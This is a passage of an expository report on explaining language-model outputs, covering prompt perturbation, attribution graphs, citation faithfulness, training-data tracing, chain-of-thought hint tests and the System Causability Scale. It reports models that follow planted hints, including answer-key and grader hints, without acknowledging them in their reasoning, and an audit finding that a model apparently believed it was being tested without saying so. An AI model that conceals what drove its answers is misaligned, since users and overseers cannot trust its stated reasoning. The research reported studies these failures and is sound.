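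Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, look for the smallest change to a coding request that makes the generated code fail. They test altered requests, starting with those closest to the original, and stop at the first failure. They found that smaller changes caused failure when the requests involved complex tasks and advanced topics, such as programs that do several things at once. Paul and colleagues note that the result depends on the distance measure, since it determines which altered request counts as the nearest.

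A classifier replaces that choice with the choice of how to classify the outputs. If the programmer tested the prime function only with 10, a function that counts the odd numbers from 3 upwards would pass, because 3, 5, 7 and 9 also make four. A second test with 20 would expose the error, because the function would print 9 instead of 8. Classifiers for political leaning or tone have no such simple fix, and any mistakes they make become part of the explanation.

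### Phrases that work together

The clarified request differs from the original in more than one way. Suppose that adding only "how many" gives 9 correct functions out of 20, adding only "up to that number" gives 10, and adding both gives 17 (these figures are also invented). Separately, the phrases add one and two correct functions to the original eight, but together they add nine. Like SHAP with the paired credit factors, a method that gives each phrase one weight splits the nine between them, so the weights don't show the programmer that most of the gain depends on using both.

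*SPEX* (2025) looks for such combinations in inputs with up to about 1,000 parts. Testing every combination would be impossible, so it assumes that only a few matter. It reproduced models' outputs about 20% more faithfully than other methods. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs only a tenth as many model runs because it uses the fact that when several parts matter together, smaller groups of them often do too.

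Repeated runs of the model take up most of the computing time in all these methods. Hiding each word of a 50-word prompt in turn and running every version ten times takes 500 runs, and testing every pair of words the same way takes another 12,250. With 60 shortened prompts, gSMILE needed about three minutes for GPT-3.5 and 20 minutes for Instruct-Pix2Pix. Few programmers would wait that long to learn which word of a short request to change when they could try a clearer request in seconds.

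Working with phrases or sentences takes less computation and usually gives the user something easier to act on than a single word such as "to". For their long story prompts, Goethals and colleagues hid whole sentences, and a typical explanation named about two. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes whole components of a prompt, runs each shortened version five times, and scores each component by how often the answer changes. One prompt asked how long two people would need to finish a jigsaw puzzle. When the researchers removed the number of pieces and the people's speeds, four of the five answers stayed the same and were still correct. Nobody could work out the answer without those numbers, so the model may have seen the puzzle in training. Relevant information may therefore get a low score because the model can supply it when it is missing from the prompt.

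*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) explains an output without running the language model again. It trains a separate model on past prompts and responses, then uses it to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen part of the output. This would let a programmer ask about the loop alone. But the separate model learns which sentences tend to occur together, so it may not show how the output would change if the programmer deleted one from the prompt.

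Another option is to give users fewer things to change. The interface in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) turns parts of a prompt into controls and highlights the text each control affected. The user can move a control and see whether the highlighted text changes as expected. Even so, the paper describes the highlights as indicators "rather than causal explanations".

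### Looking inside the model

Changing the prompt can show that a phrase affects the output, but not how the model used it. Researchers with access to a model's internals can study its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the prompt and producing each token. They can try to interpret patterns of activity called features. One tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of how these features influence one another and the next token.

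*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) uses these graphs to separate features that stay stable when the prompt's wording changes from those that vary. For the prime function, this might show whether "create" and "write" lead to the same internal process. The method needs a transcoder, an extra component that breaks part of a model's computation into separate features. The researchers could apply it only to three open models with published transcoders.

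Reading a graph also takes a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates grouping and labelling the features, but ignores which layer and which word of the prompt each feature belongs to. Computing a graph can be slow too. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip.

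Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of such tools don't "speak for themselves", and introduces a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

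A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that a reader will understand the description correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or easily interpreted descriptions, so they checked their audit findings with other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an explanation should give the meaning of an internal state in a way that somebody can verify.

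Researchers disagree about which parts of a model to explain. Much of the field studies learned features spread over many neurons, because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things. But Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that single neurons are predictable and can be described briefly.

These explanations now mainly serve developers, safety researchers and auditors. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to monitoring them and investigating unwanted behaviour. Some of these investigations examine what in the context led a model to act as it did, which is close to what the programmer wants to know. But the programmer can't see the activations of a closed coding tool and would need an expert to interpret them.

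Work on explaining generated code is at an early stage. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to infer whether code is correct, but its experiments use a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, and exclude prompts longer than 550 characters. The request for a prime counter would fit within that limit, but the project files a coding agent reads usually wouldn't.

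## Showing sources and the model's stated reasoning

Most chatbot users see links to web pages and, often, text in which the model appears to think the question through, but never word weights or attribution graphs. The links and the text are easy to read and seem to show where the answer came from, but whether they do depends on how the software produced them.

### How links get into an answer

A language model can answer many questions from what it learned in training, but then it has no page to link to. To show sources, a chatbot normally uses retrieval. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries, a search engine returns passages from web pages, and the software adds these passages to the model's input. The answer depends on both the passages and the training.

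*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records this process for 80 questions, each put to ChatGPT 20 times. With GPT-5.5 Instant, a search returned about 23 main pages on average, and ChatGPT cited six or seven. Its queries never repeated the user's question word for word, and when the question was in Chinese, about 70% of the runs searched only in English. Of the pages found for a question, 44.5% appeared in only one of the 20 runs, so someone who asks again may well get different sources.

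Some answers have no sources because the model didn't search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. They then turned search off and repeated the prompts that had triggered it. An AI judge rated GPT's answers as more factual with search than without (3.50 against 2.81 out of 5), but Claude's as slightly less factual with search (3.29 against 3.41). So an answer with links isn't always better than one without.

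Systems also differ in when they attach the links. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes some that write the answer first and then search for pages that agree with it. Others give the model passages to read but choose the links in a separate search afterwards. In both cases the system writes the sentence before looking for its source, so the link can't show where the sentence came from. In a third approach, the model writes numbered markers as it goes, each standing for a passage it has been given. Those markers may reflect what the model used, but they aren't guaranteed to.

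### A page that agrees and a page that mattered

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited page supports the statement. They call it faithful only if the model also retrieved the page and the page had a causal effect on the statement.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved page says that Berlin is the capital, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model hardly needs either page to answer. If it produces "Berlin" from memory and then cites the first page because it contains the same answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites the nightlife page because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is also wrong. A user who opens the cited page can spot the wrong citation, but the correct one looks the same whether or not it is faithful.

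This hardly matters to someone only checking a simple fact, since the page confirms it either way. It matters more when the source might change. Suppose a chatbot says that two medicines are safe together and links to a leaflet. If the answer came from training, it may stay the same after the manufacturer revises the leaflet. Wallat and colleagues are also concerned about law and medicine because the documents are complex and a reader may struggle to judge whether a page supports a statement.

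To test for unfaithful citations, they copied words from a model's answer into a passage the answer hadn't cited, then checked whether the model cited that passage instead. They concluded that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

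The control measures how often the model would have cited the passage anyway:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The effect was between 9% and 15% of the claims tested on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better overall. A system can therefore become better at answering without becoming better at showing where its answers come from.

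The control also shows why raw percentages can mislead. In one version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. After planting, between 79% and 90% of the answers cited that passage, but all of them had cited it before, so the high rate does not show that the planting had an effect. The 57% came from a different, much larger model, but it is also a raw rate, so it may be too high.

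The improved test still has gaps. Adding "Heath Ledger plays the" to a text about the Joker makes that text support the claim a little, so switching the citation to it isn't completely unreasonable. A model that answers from memory would also pass if it always cited the right article. The 9–15% figure shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a text, but it doesn't measure how many citations are unfaithful in total.

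### How often the linked pages support the claims

Researchers can measure support more directly by splitting an answer into claims and comparing each with the linked pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, did this for the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and extracted 98,020 claims from the summaries. The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. About 4.1% of all claims conflicted with the pages, and the pages didn't appear to address another 7.0%, though the software may have missed text that supported some of these.

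If each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, an answer with ten claims would contain at least one unsupported claim about 69% of the time (1 − 0.89¹⁰). Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would make the true figure lower.

Xu and colleagues also found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim. A link to a respected website therefore doesn't show that the page supports the claim, though readers may assume it does.

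Amani and colleagues found weaker links in conversations that people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and in their own tests of the companies' models. The link right after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time, depending on the system, though other links in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. In ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited, so a user who opened every link would still not find that support. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any of the pages.

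These figures look much worse than Google's partly because Amani and colleagues counted the nearest link separately from the others. The material probably differs too, since a conversation contains more advice and opinion than a summary of search results. The AI judge also rated the unsupported claims in ChatGPT's answers as less factual, giving them an average of 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the nearest link supported. A reader who follows a link and can't find the claim therefore has good reason to doubt it.

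Tools that write long research reports have similar problems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks on which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Such benchmarks don't check whether the linked page exists, according to the paper, which reports that 3–13% of addresses were made up. Amani and colleagues found only 1–2% in chatbot answers. A made-up address is easier to detect than a real page that doesn't contain the claim, because the link doesn't work.

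### Tracing an answer to training data

When a model answers from memory, the closest thing to a source is its training data. Companies rarely publish this data, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an OLMo answer with all 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, used to train the model. It works in five steps:

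1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer as a whole.

The tool measures a phrase's distinctiveness by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. If every token in a ten-token phrase makes up 1% of the data, the product is 10⁻²⁰. A phrase of five rarer tokens, each making up 0.01%, gets the same score, so a short unusual phrase can rank as high as a long ordinary one.

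The tool can search trillions of tokens quickly because it sorts the data in advance. Its index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Repeatedly halving a list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps. The search took about four and a half seconds for a typical answer of 458 tokens.

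In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found these words in the training data, and the user could open the original web page to judge whether it was reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, and the document might be wrong. The tool finds only exact wording, so it misses a page if the model learned a fact from it but worded the fact differently.

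Exact matching is a particular problem for code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on stretches of seven tokens. On stretches longer than 15, each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many files share. The prime function would probably have the same problem. Many tutorials contain the line `if n % d == 0`, but a tutorial with the same loop and `i` in place of `d` wouldn't match. The programmer would learn that the line is common, which wouldn't help find the fault.

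A different approach estimates influence, meaning how much a training document changed what the model writes. For a document z, prompt x and output y, one way to define it is

influence(z) = log p(y | x, trained on everything) − log p(y | x, trained on everything except z)

A positive number means that the document made the output more likely. Calculating this exactly would require retraining the model 3.2 billion times, which isn't feasible, so researchers estimate it from how small changes to the model's internal numbers would affect the output. Liu and colleagues say that even these estimates take too much computation when the training data contains trillions of tokens.

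Researchers have therefore tried influence methods on a smaller scale. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test that trains a language model further on a set of short texts and picks out facts the model can state only afterwards. A good method should then find the texts containing each fact. The test is sensible, but it assumes that the model learned each fact from the texts that state it.

An influence score comes closer to explaining why the model wrote something, but it can still be misleading for the prime function. If thousands of tutorials contain the same loop, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Each tutorial would therefore score close to zero, even though together they may be the main reason the model writes that loop so readily. Neither influence nor matching would show whether the function does what the programmer asked.

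### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the answer and often improves it. But the answer can also be determined early, or by factors that never appear in the text.

Some chatbots show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. The summary, usually written by another model, may omit an important detail. Even an accurate summary reflects how the model reached its answer no better than the full reasoning does.

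Users can also ask the model to explain an answer it has already given. That explanation can't have contributed to the answer, because the model produces it afterwards. The model reads the conversation, including its own answer, and writes a likely reply to "Why did you say that?" The reply may be correct, but the model could produce much the same one for an answer that somebody else had written.

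### Testing reasoning with hints

A common way to test a model's written reasoning is to give the model a hint and check whether the reasoning acknowledges that the model used it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. If the model switched to that wrong answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

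Across 10,276 such cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The lowest rate for any model was 39.7%, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and the highest was 89.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently more open about it. The kind of hint made a big difference:

| What the hint said about the wrong answer | How often the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
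| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The top two hints are the most likely to come up in ordinary use, because people often tell a chatbot what an expert thinks or remind it of what it said before. If the model just follows such a hint, the conclusion may appear in its reasoning as if the model had reached it independently.

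The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young also tried a more lenient method, which first searched the reasoning for keywords and used AI judges only when it found none. This raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often without saying that the professor's opinion had decided the answer. Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, since even a harmless rewording can change a model's answer. Only some of those changes would land on the hinted answer, so this probably affects Young's results only slightly.

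An earlier Anthropic study from 2025, whose design Young followed, found lower acknowledgement rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 25%, and DeepSeek-R1's was 39%, compared with 74.8% in Young's study. Young suggests the difference may come from more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and the judge's broader definition of acknowledgement. In both studies, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left out the hint that changed its answer in at least a quarter of cases.

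A model's stated reasoning may also mention some influences more often than others. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A user who gets a correct answer may therefore have little idea what the model relied on.

Users who read only the final answer learn even less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with each hint. In 55.4% of cases where a model followed a hint, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both 32.4% of the time and in neither 11.8% of the time. At the extreme, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers. Word searches are crude, since a model can write "source" or "pattern" for other reasons,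 but the gap is large enough that a product that hides the reasoning probably hides a lot of relevant information. Both of Young's studies used the models' full reasoning, so the rates don't carry over to summaries of it.

Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied ordinary test questions. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" Models trained to reason before answering were faithful more often than others, but not always.

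### Can unfaithful reasoning still be useful?

One reply to these experiments is that users often need to know whether an answer is right, not how the model reached it, and written steps can help them check. A student can follow a proof line by line without caring whether the author discovered it in that order. Ehsan and Riedl similarly argue that an explanation can help people decide what to do even if it comes only from observing a system's inputs and outputs.

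This reply works well when the steps contain everything needed to judge the result, as they do in arithmetic. It is weaker when the problem is something the reasoning left out. Suppose a user mentions that a colleague suspects a certain illness, and the chatbot agrees and lists sensible reasons. Each reason could be true, but the chatbot might have found equally sensible reasons for a different illness if the colleague had named that one. Checking the list wouldn't reveal this, but asking again in a new conversation without mentioning the colleague might.

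Reasoning may also be more faithful on hard tasks than the hint experiments suggest. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model can pick option B because a professor did, without working anything out. But it would struggle to multiply two long numbers without writing down the intermediate results, so those steps are more likely to have affected its answer. The paper also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so a user who reads all of the reasoning may spend time on steps that had no effect on the result.

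### What these explanations would reveal about the prime function

Suppose the coding tool searches the web and puts a link under the prime function. If the linked page is called "How to check whether a number is prime", the programmer might notice the mistake from the title alone. A general page about primes in Python probably wouldn't help, because it would only confirm that the loop is a standard test for a prime number. Each line of the function could have a good source, and the function would still not count anything. Links help people check whether statements are true, but here the code doesn't match the programmer's request, and the web page contains no information about that request.

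A link to one of the project's own files, such as the old note about a prime test, could be more useful. The programmer could check whether the note affected the output by deleting it and running the request several more times.

The tool's written reasoning could reveal the fault even sooner. If it included "The user enters a number, so I need to check whether it is prime", the programmer could see the misunderstanding without reading the code. If it included only "I'll go through the numbers and count the primes", the misunderstanding would not be visible, at least until someone compared that sentence with the loop.

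Whether the programmer needs faithful reasoning depends on what they do next. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) separates faithfulness from truthfulness, which means agreement with the facts. A true description of the loop is enough to decide whether to keep the function, whatever made the model write it. But if the old note caused the problem and the reasoning mentions only the request, the note works like one of Young's hints, and the programmer could waste time rewording the request.

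Asking the tool afterwards is even less reliable. If the programmer writes, "This doesn't count anything. Why did you do it like that?", the tool might reply that it took "the user's input" to mean a single number to test. The tool could easily give this convincing reply even if the note had been the cause, because the programmer has already told it what was wrong.

### Whether people catch more errors

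A link can help people find an error only if they open it. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%, without making users more satisfied. Some people probably stopped because they had found what they needed, but they also opened fewer pages where they might have noticed a mistake. In another experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. These results suggest that people take in the summary whether or not they check it, but they don't show whether the links under a summary help readers notice a false claim.

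Checking seven linked pages for two minutes each also takes 14 minutes for one answer, and by the estimates above, the reader may still not find some of the claims. Links are more practical when they lead to the exact passage, and when the reader checks only the claims that affect what they will do.

A written rationale has a different weakness. It nearly always supports the answer it comes with, so a user who gets a wrong answer also gets reasons to believe it. The explanations in the signature experiment described earlier didn't help people identify more signatures correctly. They used coloured pixels instead of text, but the result is still a reason for caution about written rationales.

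Ehsan and Riedl suggest that the system challenge its answer instead of defending it, by breaking the user's question into smaller, related questions that are easier to check. This gives a model that is unreliable on the subject more chances to make a visible mistake. They report that such questions have made people better at judging whether to trust a model's answer. For the prime function, the tool could ask what the code prints for 10 and which variable holds the number of primes. If it answers "4" and "`total`", the programmer can run the code, see "Not prime", and know within a minute that the tool's account doesn't match the function.

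## Testing whether an explanation has worked

The company that sells the coding tool may want to know whether an explanation the tool prints helps anyone. It can ask programmers what they think of the explanation, or check what they can do after reading it. Asking is quicker, and a questionnaire for causability already exists.

### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, introduced the System Causability Scale (SCS) as a quick way to find out whether an explanation, or the screen that presents it, suits its purpose. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In paraphrase, they are:

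1. The data covered all the known causes that matter, in enough detail.
2. I understood the explanations as they applied to my work.
3. I could get more or less detail when I wanted it.
4. I could follow the explanations without help.
5. The explanations helped me see what causes what.
6. I could use the explanations together with what I already knew.
7. The explanations did not contradict each other.
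8. Most people would soon learn to understand them.
9. I did not need further sources, such as medical guidelines.
10. The explanations came promptly and efficiently.

The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. In the published example, a doctor in Ottawa rated the Framingham tool, which estimates a patient's risk of coronary artery disease over ten years from facts such as age, smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure. The doctor's ratings, in the order of the list, give

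(3 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 50 = 43/50 = 0.86.

This example shows how to calculate the score, but it isn't evidence that the scale works. Only one doctor rated the tool, and Holzinger and colleagues don't describe the explanation the doctor had in mind.

### What the score hides

The scale doesn't start at zero, so a score of 0.86 isn't equivalent to 86%. Someone who strongly disagrees with all ten statements still scores 10/50, or 0.2, and someone who is neutral throughout scores 0.6.

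The SCS is modelled on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from 1986 about how easy a system is to use. The older scale converts each answer to a number from 0 to 4 and multiplies the total by 2.5, so scores run from 0 to 100. With the same conversion, the doctor's ratings give a score of (43 − 10) × 2.5 = 82.5.

| Answers | SCS score | Rescaled to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree with everything | 0.20 | 0 |
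| Neutral throughout | 0.60 | 50 |
| Ratings that add up to 34 | 0.68 | 60 |
| The doctor's ratings | 0.86 | 82.5 |
| Strongly agree with everything | 1.00 | 100 |

The difference matters because researchers have borrowed a threshold from the older scale. Many years of results put the average usability score at 68 out of 100. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) write that an SCS score of 0.68 "indicates an average response", citing Holzinger and colleagues, who give that average only for the usability scale. An SCS score of 0.68 is equivalent to 60 on the usability scale, and a usability score of 68 is equivalent to about 0.74 on the SCS. Even 0.74 wouldn't be a meaningful average for explanations, because it comes from questions about usability. The skin specialists in Furby and colleagues' study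 gave an overall score of 0.68, which means only that their answers averaged 3.4, a little above neutral.

The total also doesn't show which statements people agreed with. A doctor could strongly agree with eight of them, disagree that they understood the explanations, and strongly disagree that the explanations helped with cause and effect, and would also score 43/50. Someone who strongly agrees with everything out of politeness scores a perfect 1.0, because all ten statements favour the explanation. The usability scale alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, so the same person would get 50 out of 100.

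Holzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that adding up the answers treats the steps between them as equal, when the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not be as large as the step from "neutral" to "agree". A team that uses the scale should therefore report how people answered each statement as well as the total.

### The ten statements and the prime function

Holzinger and colleagues wrote the scale with medicine in mind. Four of its ten statements already suit an explanation of the prime function, but the other six need changes.

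| Statement | Does it suit the prime function? | Possible rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causes in the data | No, because the request has no data with known causes | The explanation covered everything that affects what the function prints |
| 2. Understood for my work | Yes | |
| 3. Level of detail | Only if the programmer can ask for more | I could ask about any line I didn't understand |
| 4. No help needed | Yes | |
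| 5. Cause and effect | Unclear which causes it means | Two statements: I can see why the function prints what it prints; I can see why the tool wrote this function |
| 6. Fits what I knew | Yes | |
| 7. No contradictions | Only if there are several explanations | The explanation matched what the function printed when I ran it |
| 8. Most people would learn | Poorly, because it calls for a guess about others | Drop it |
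| 9. No further sources | Partly, because the examples are medical | I could check the explanation without searching elsewhere |
| 10. Prompt and efficient | Yes | |

The first statement makes sense for the Framingham tool because doctors know the main causes of heart disease and can see whether the form includes them. A programmer could apply it to the files and instructions that influenced the coding tool, but could not tell whether a list of them was complete.

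Agreeing with the statement about further sources raises the score, but a programmer who looks nothing up may not have checked the explanation.

Most of the reworded statements would still fail to detect a false explanation. A programmer who wrongly believes that `total` counts primes could honestly agree with all of them except the new version of the seventh, which requires running the function before answering. A team that rewords the scale can no longer compare its results with published SCS scores, but those scores are hard to interpret anyway.

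### Scores for explanations written by language models

In *APOLLO*, Desolda, Greco and Viganò (2024) used the SCS to evaluate warnings about phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or other personal details. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a short explanation of why each of four emails was dangerous. Twenty people saw the emails and warnings in an online survey, and the average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.84.

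One of the four explanations was wrong. The tool had correctly recognised an email from Facebook as genuine, but the researchers forced it to give a reason for suspicion. It warned that a link labelled "protect your account" led to a suspicious website. This explanation scored 0.79, the lowest of the four, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A team that had tested only this explanation would have had no reason to suspect that it was false.

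Desolda and colleagues are more optimistic, and think people could tell something was wrong with the false warning. People trusted it slightly less, rating it 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.05 to 4.25 for the other warnings. About 62% thought it was meant to keep them away from the website, compared with 76% for the others. With only 20 participants, their interpretation is possible but far from certain, and most people still took the warning at face value.

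Participants rated their ability to change the level of detail at 3.4 on average, which is above neutral, even though the warnings were fixed text that they couldn't adjust. Some of them may have been agreeing out of habit. An open question about confusing words was more useful because the answers showed which words to fix. Participants named "domain" seven times and "top-level" five times.

Furby and colleagues' study shows that SCS scores can be high even without an explanation. In one part, 104 people, most of them university staff or students, played blackjack with a program that suggested moves. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the facts behind it, such as the total value of the player's cards. With the more accurate version of the program, people who saw these facts gave an average SCS score of 0.78, and people who got no explanation gave 0.74. Those without an explanation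 may have been rating the suggestions, or just how much they liked the program. The phishing study had no such comparison for the SCS, so nobody can tell how much of its 0.79 to 0.84 was due to the explanations.

A single total can also hide a trade-off. In *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024) considered the SCS but built their own questionnaire of 24 statements, three of them about causability. GPT-4 explained why pizzas arrived late, why parking fines took so long to process and why loan offers were delayed. Participants compared each explanation with a reference version by the researchers. They rated the explanation's fidelity (whether it was complete and true and gave the causes) separately from how easy it was to understand.

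For some participants, the researchers gave GPT-4 extra information about the process or its causes to use in its explanations. In all three examples, these participants rated the explanations higher for fidelity but lower for ease of understanding, after adjustment for their curiosity and trust in the tool. The two changes would partly cancel out in an SCS score.

But the evidence for this trade-off is weak. The study had only 47 usable responses, and in a plain comparison of the groups, only one of the six differences was clearly more than chance: the parking-fine explanations became harder to understand. Fahland and colleagues report significant effects in all six cases after the adjustment, but their test covers the extra information, trust and curiosity together, so trust alone could have produced the result. People who trusted the tool rated its explanations higher in every example.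 A questionnaire about an explanation may therefore partly measure what people already thought of the tool.

### Checks on the questionnaire itself

Before relying on a questionnaire, researchers normally check that its statements measure what they are supposed to. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, did part of this for an Italian version of the SCS. After translating it into Italian and back, they asked 15 experts whether each statement was necessary, and used the answers to calculate

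ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2),

where N is the number of experts and n is how many of them called the statement necessary. The ratio is 1 if all of them did and 0 if exactly half did. The statement that most people would soon learn to understand the explanations got only 0.08, well below the required 0.49, so Attanasio and Mortezapour dropped it. They divide the sum of the other nine ratings by 45.

They also reworded the statements about causes in the data, the level of detail, and cause and effect. The statement about the level of detail may now measure something else, because the new version, which is roughly "I was able to adjust the level of detail according to the requests received" in English, sounds like someone adapting an explanation for other people. The statement about cause and effect got a ratio of 0.55, the lowest of those kept, which is awkward for a scale meant to measure causal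 understanding.

Five students then thought aloud while filling in the questionnaire, which led to only minor changes. These checks can show that the statements seem relevant and clear, but not whether people who give high ratings have understood more. They also can't show whether the same person would give the same answers a month later, which Attanasio and Mortezapour leave to future work.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* that the designers of both the SCS and the usability scale aimed for brevity rather than "absolute validity". The paper's own questionnaire measures how well people understand the fields a model uses, such as "income" or "character" in a loan decision. The researchers developed it with expert interviews, two focus groups and a pilot with 89 people, then collected answers from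 1,440 participants. Factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together, sorted the statements into two groups.

Factor analysis has shown that the usability scale measures both how usable a system is and how easy it is to learn. The SCS may also mix several qualities, but Holzinger and colleagues don't report a factor analysis of it. Rossberg and colleagues validated their questionnaire thoroughly, but they say it measures how well people think they understand a field, not whether they are right.

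### How researchers have evaluated explanations

In *Explainable Generative AI*, Kumarage and Saarela examined how 45 studies published up to April 2025 had evaluated their explanations. They list 13 studies with techniques that nobody had evaluated, nine that relied on experts, and 14 that used anecdotal evidence, such as the researchers' own impressions of some pictures. They call surveys of users "rare" and give one example.

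Measurements were the most common method, but many of them assessed the model rather than its explanations. Kumarage and Saarela list 14 studies that reported the model's performance, such as its accuracy. A phishing detector can be right 97% of the time and still give explanations that nobody understands. Kumarage and Saarela also name 11 studies with measures aimed at the explanation itself, such as its readability or whether users relied on the system when they should.

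Some studies used several methods and appear in more than one list, so the numbers don't add up to 45. The numbers also depend on how the reviewers classified each study. For example, the workshops that Sun and colleagues held with software engineers count as evaluation by experts, although the engineers were also likely users. Still, the review leaves little doubt that researchers seldom tested whether the intended users had understood an explanation.

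### Finding out what people can do

To find out whether a programmer's beliefs about a generated function are correct, somebody has to give the programmer a task that they can get wrong, because a questionnaire can't show this.

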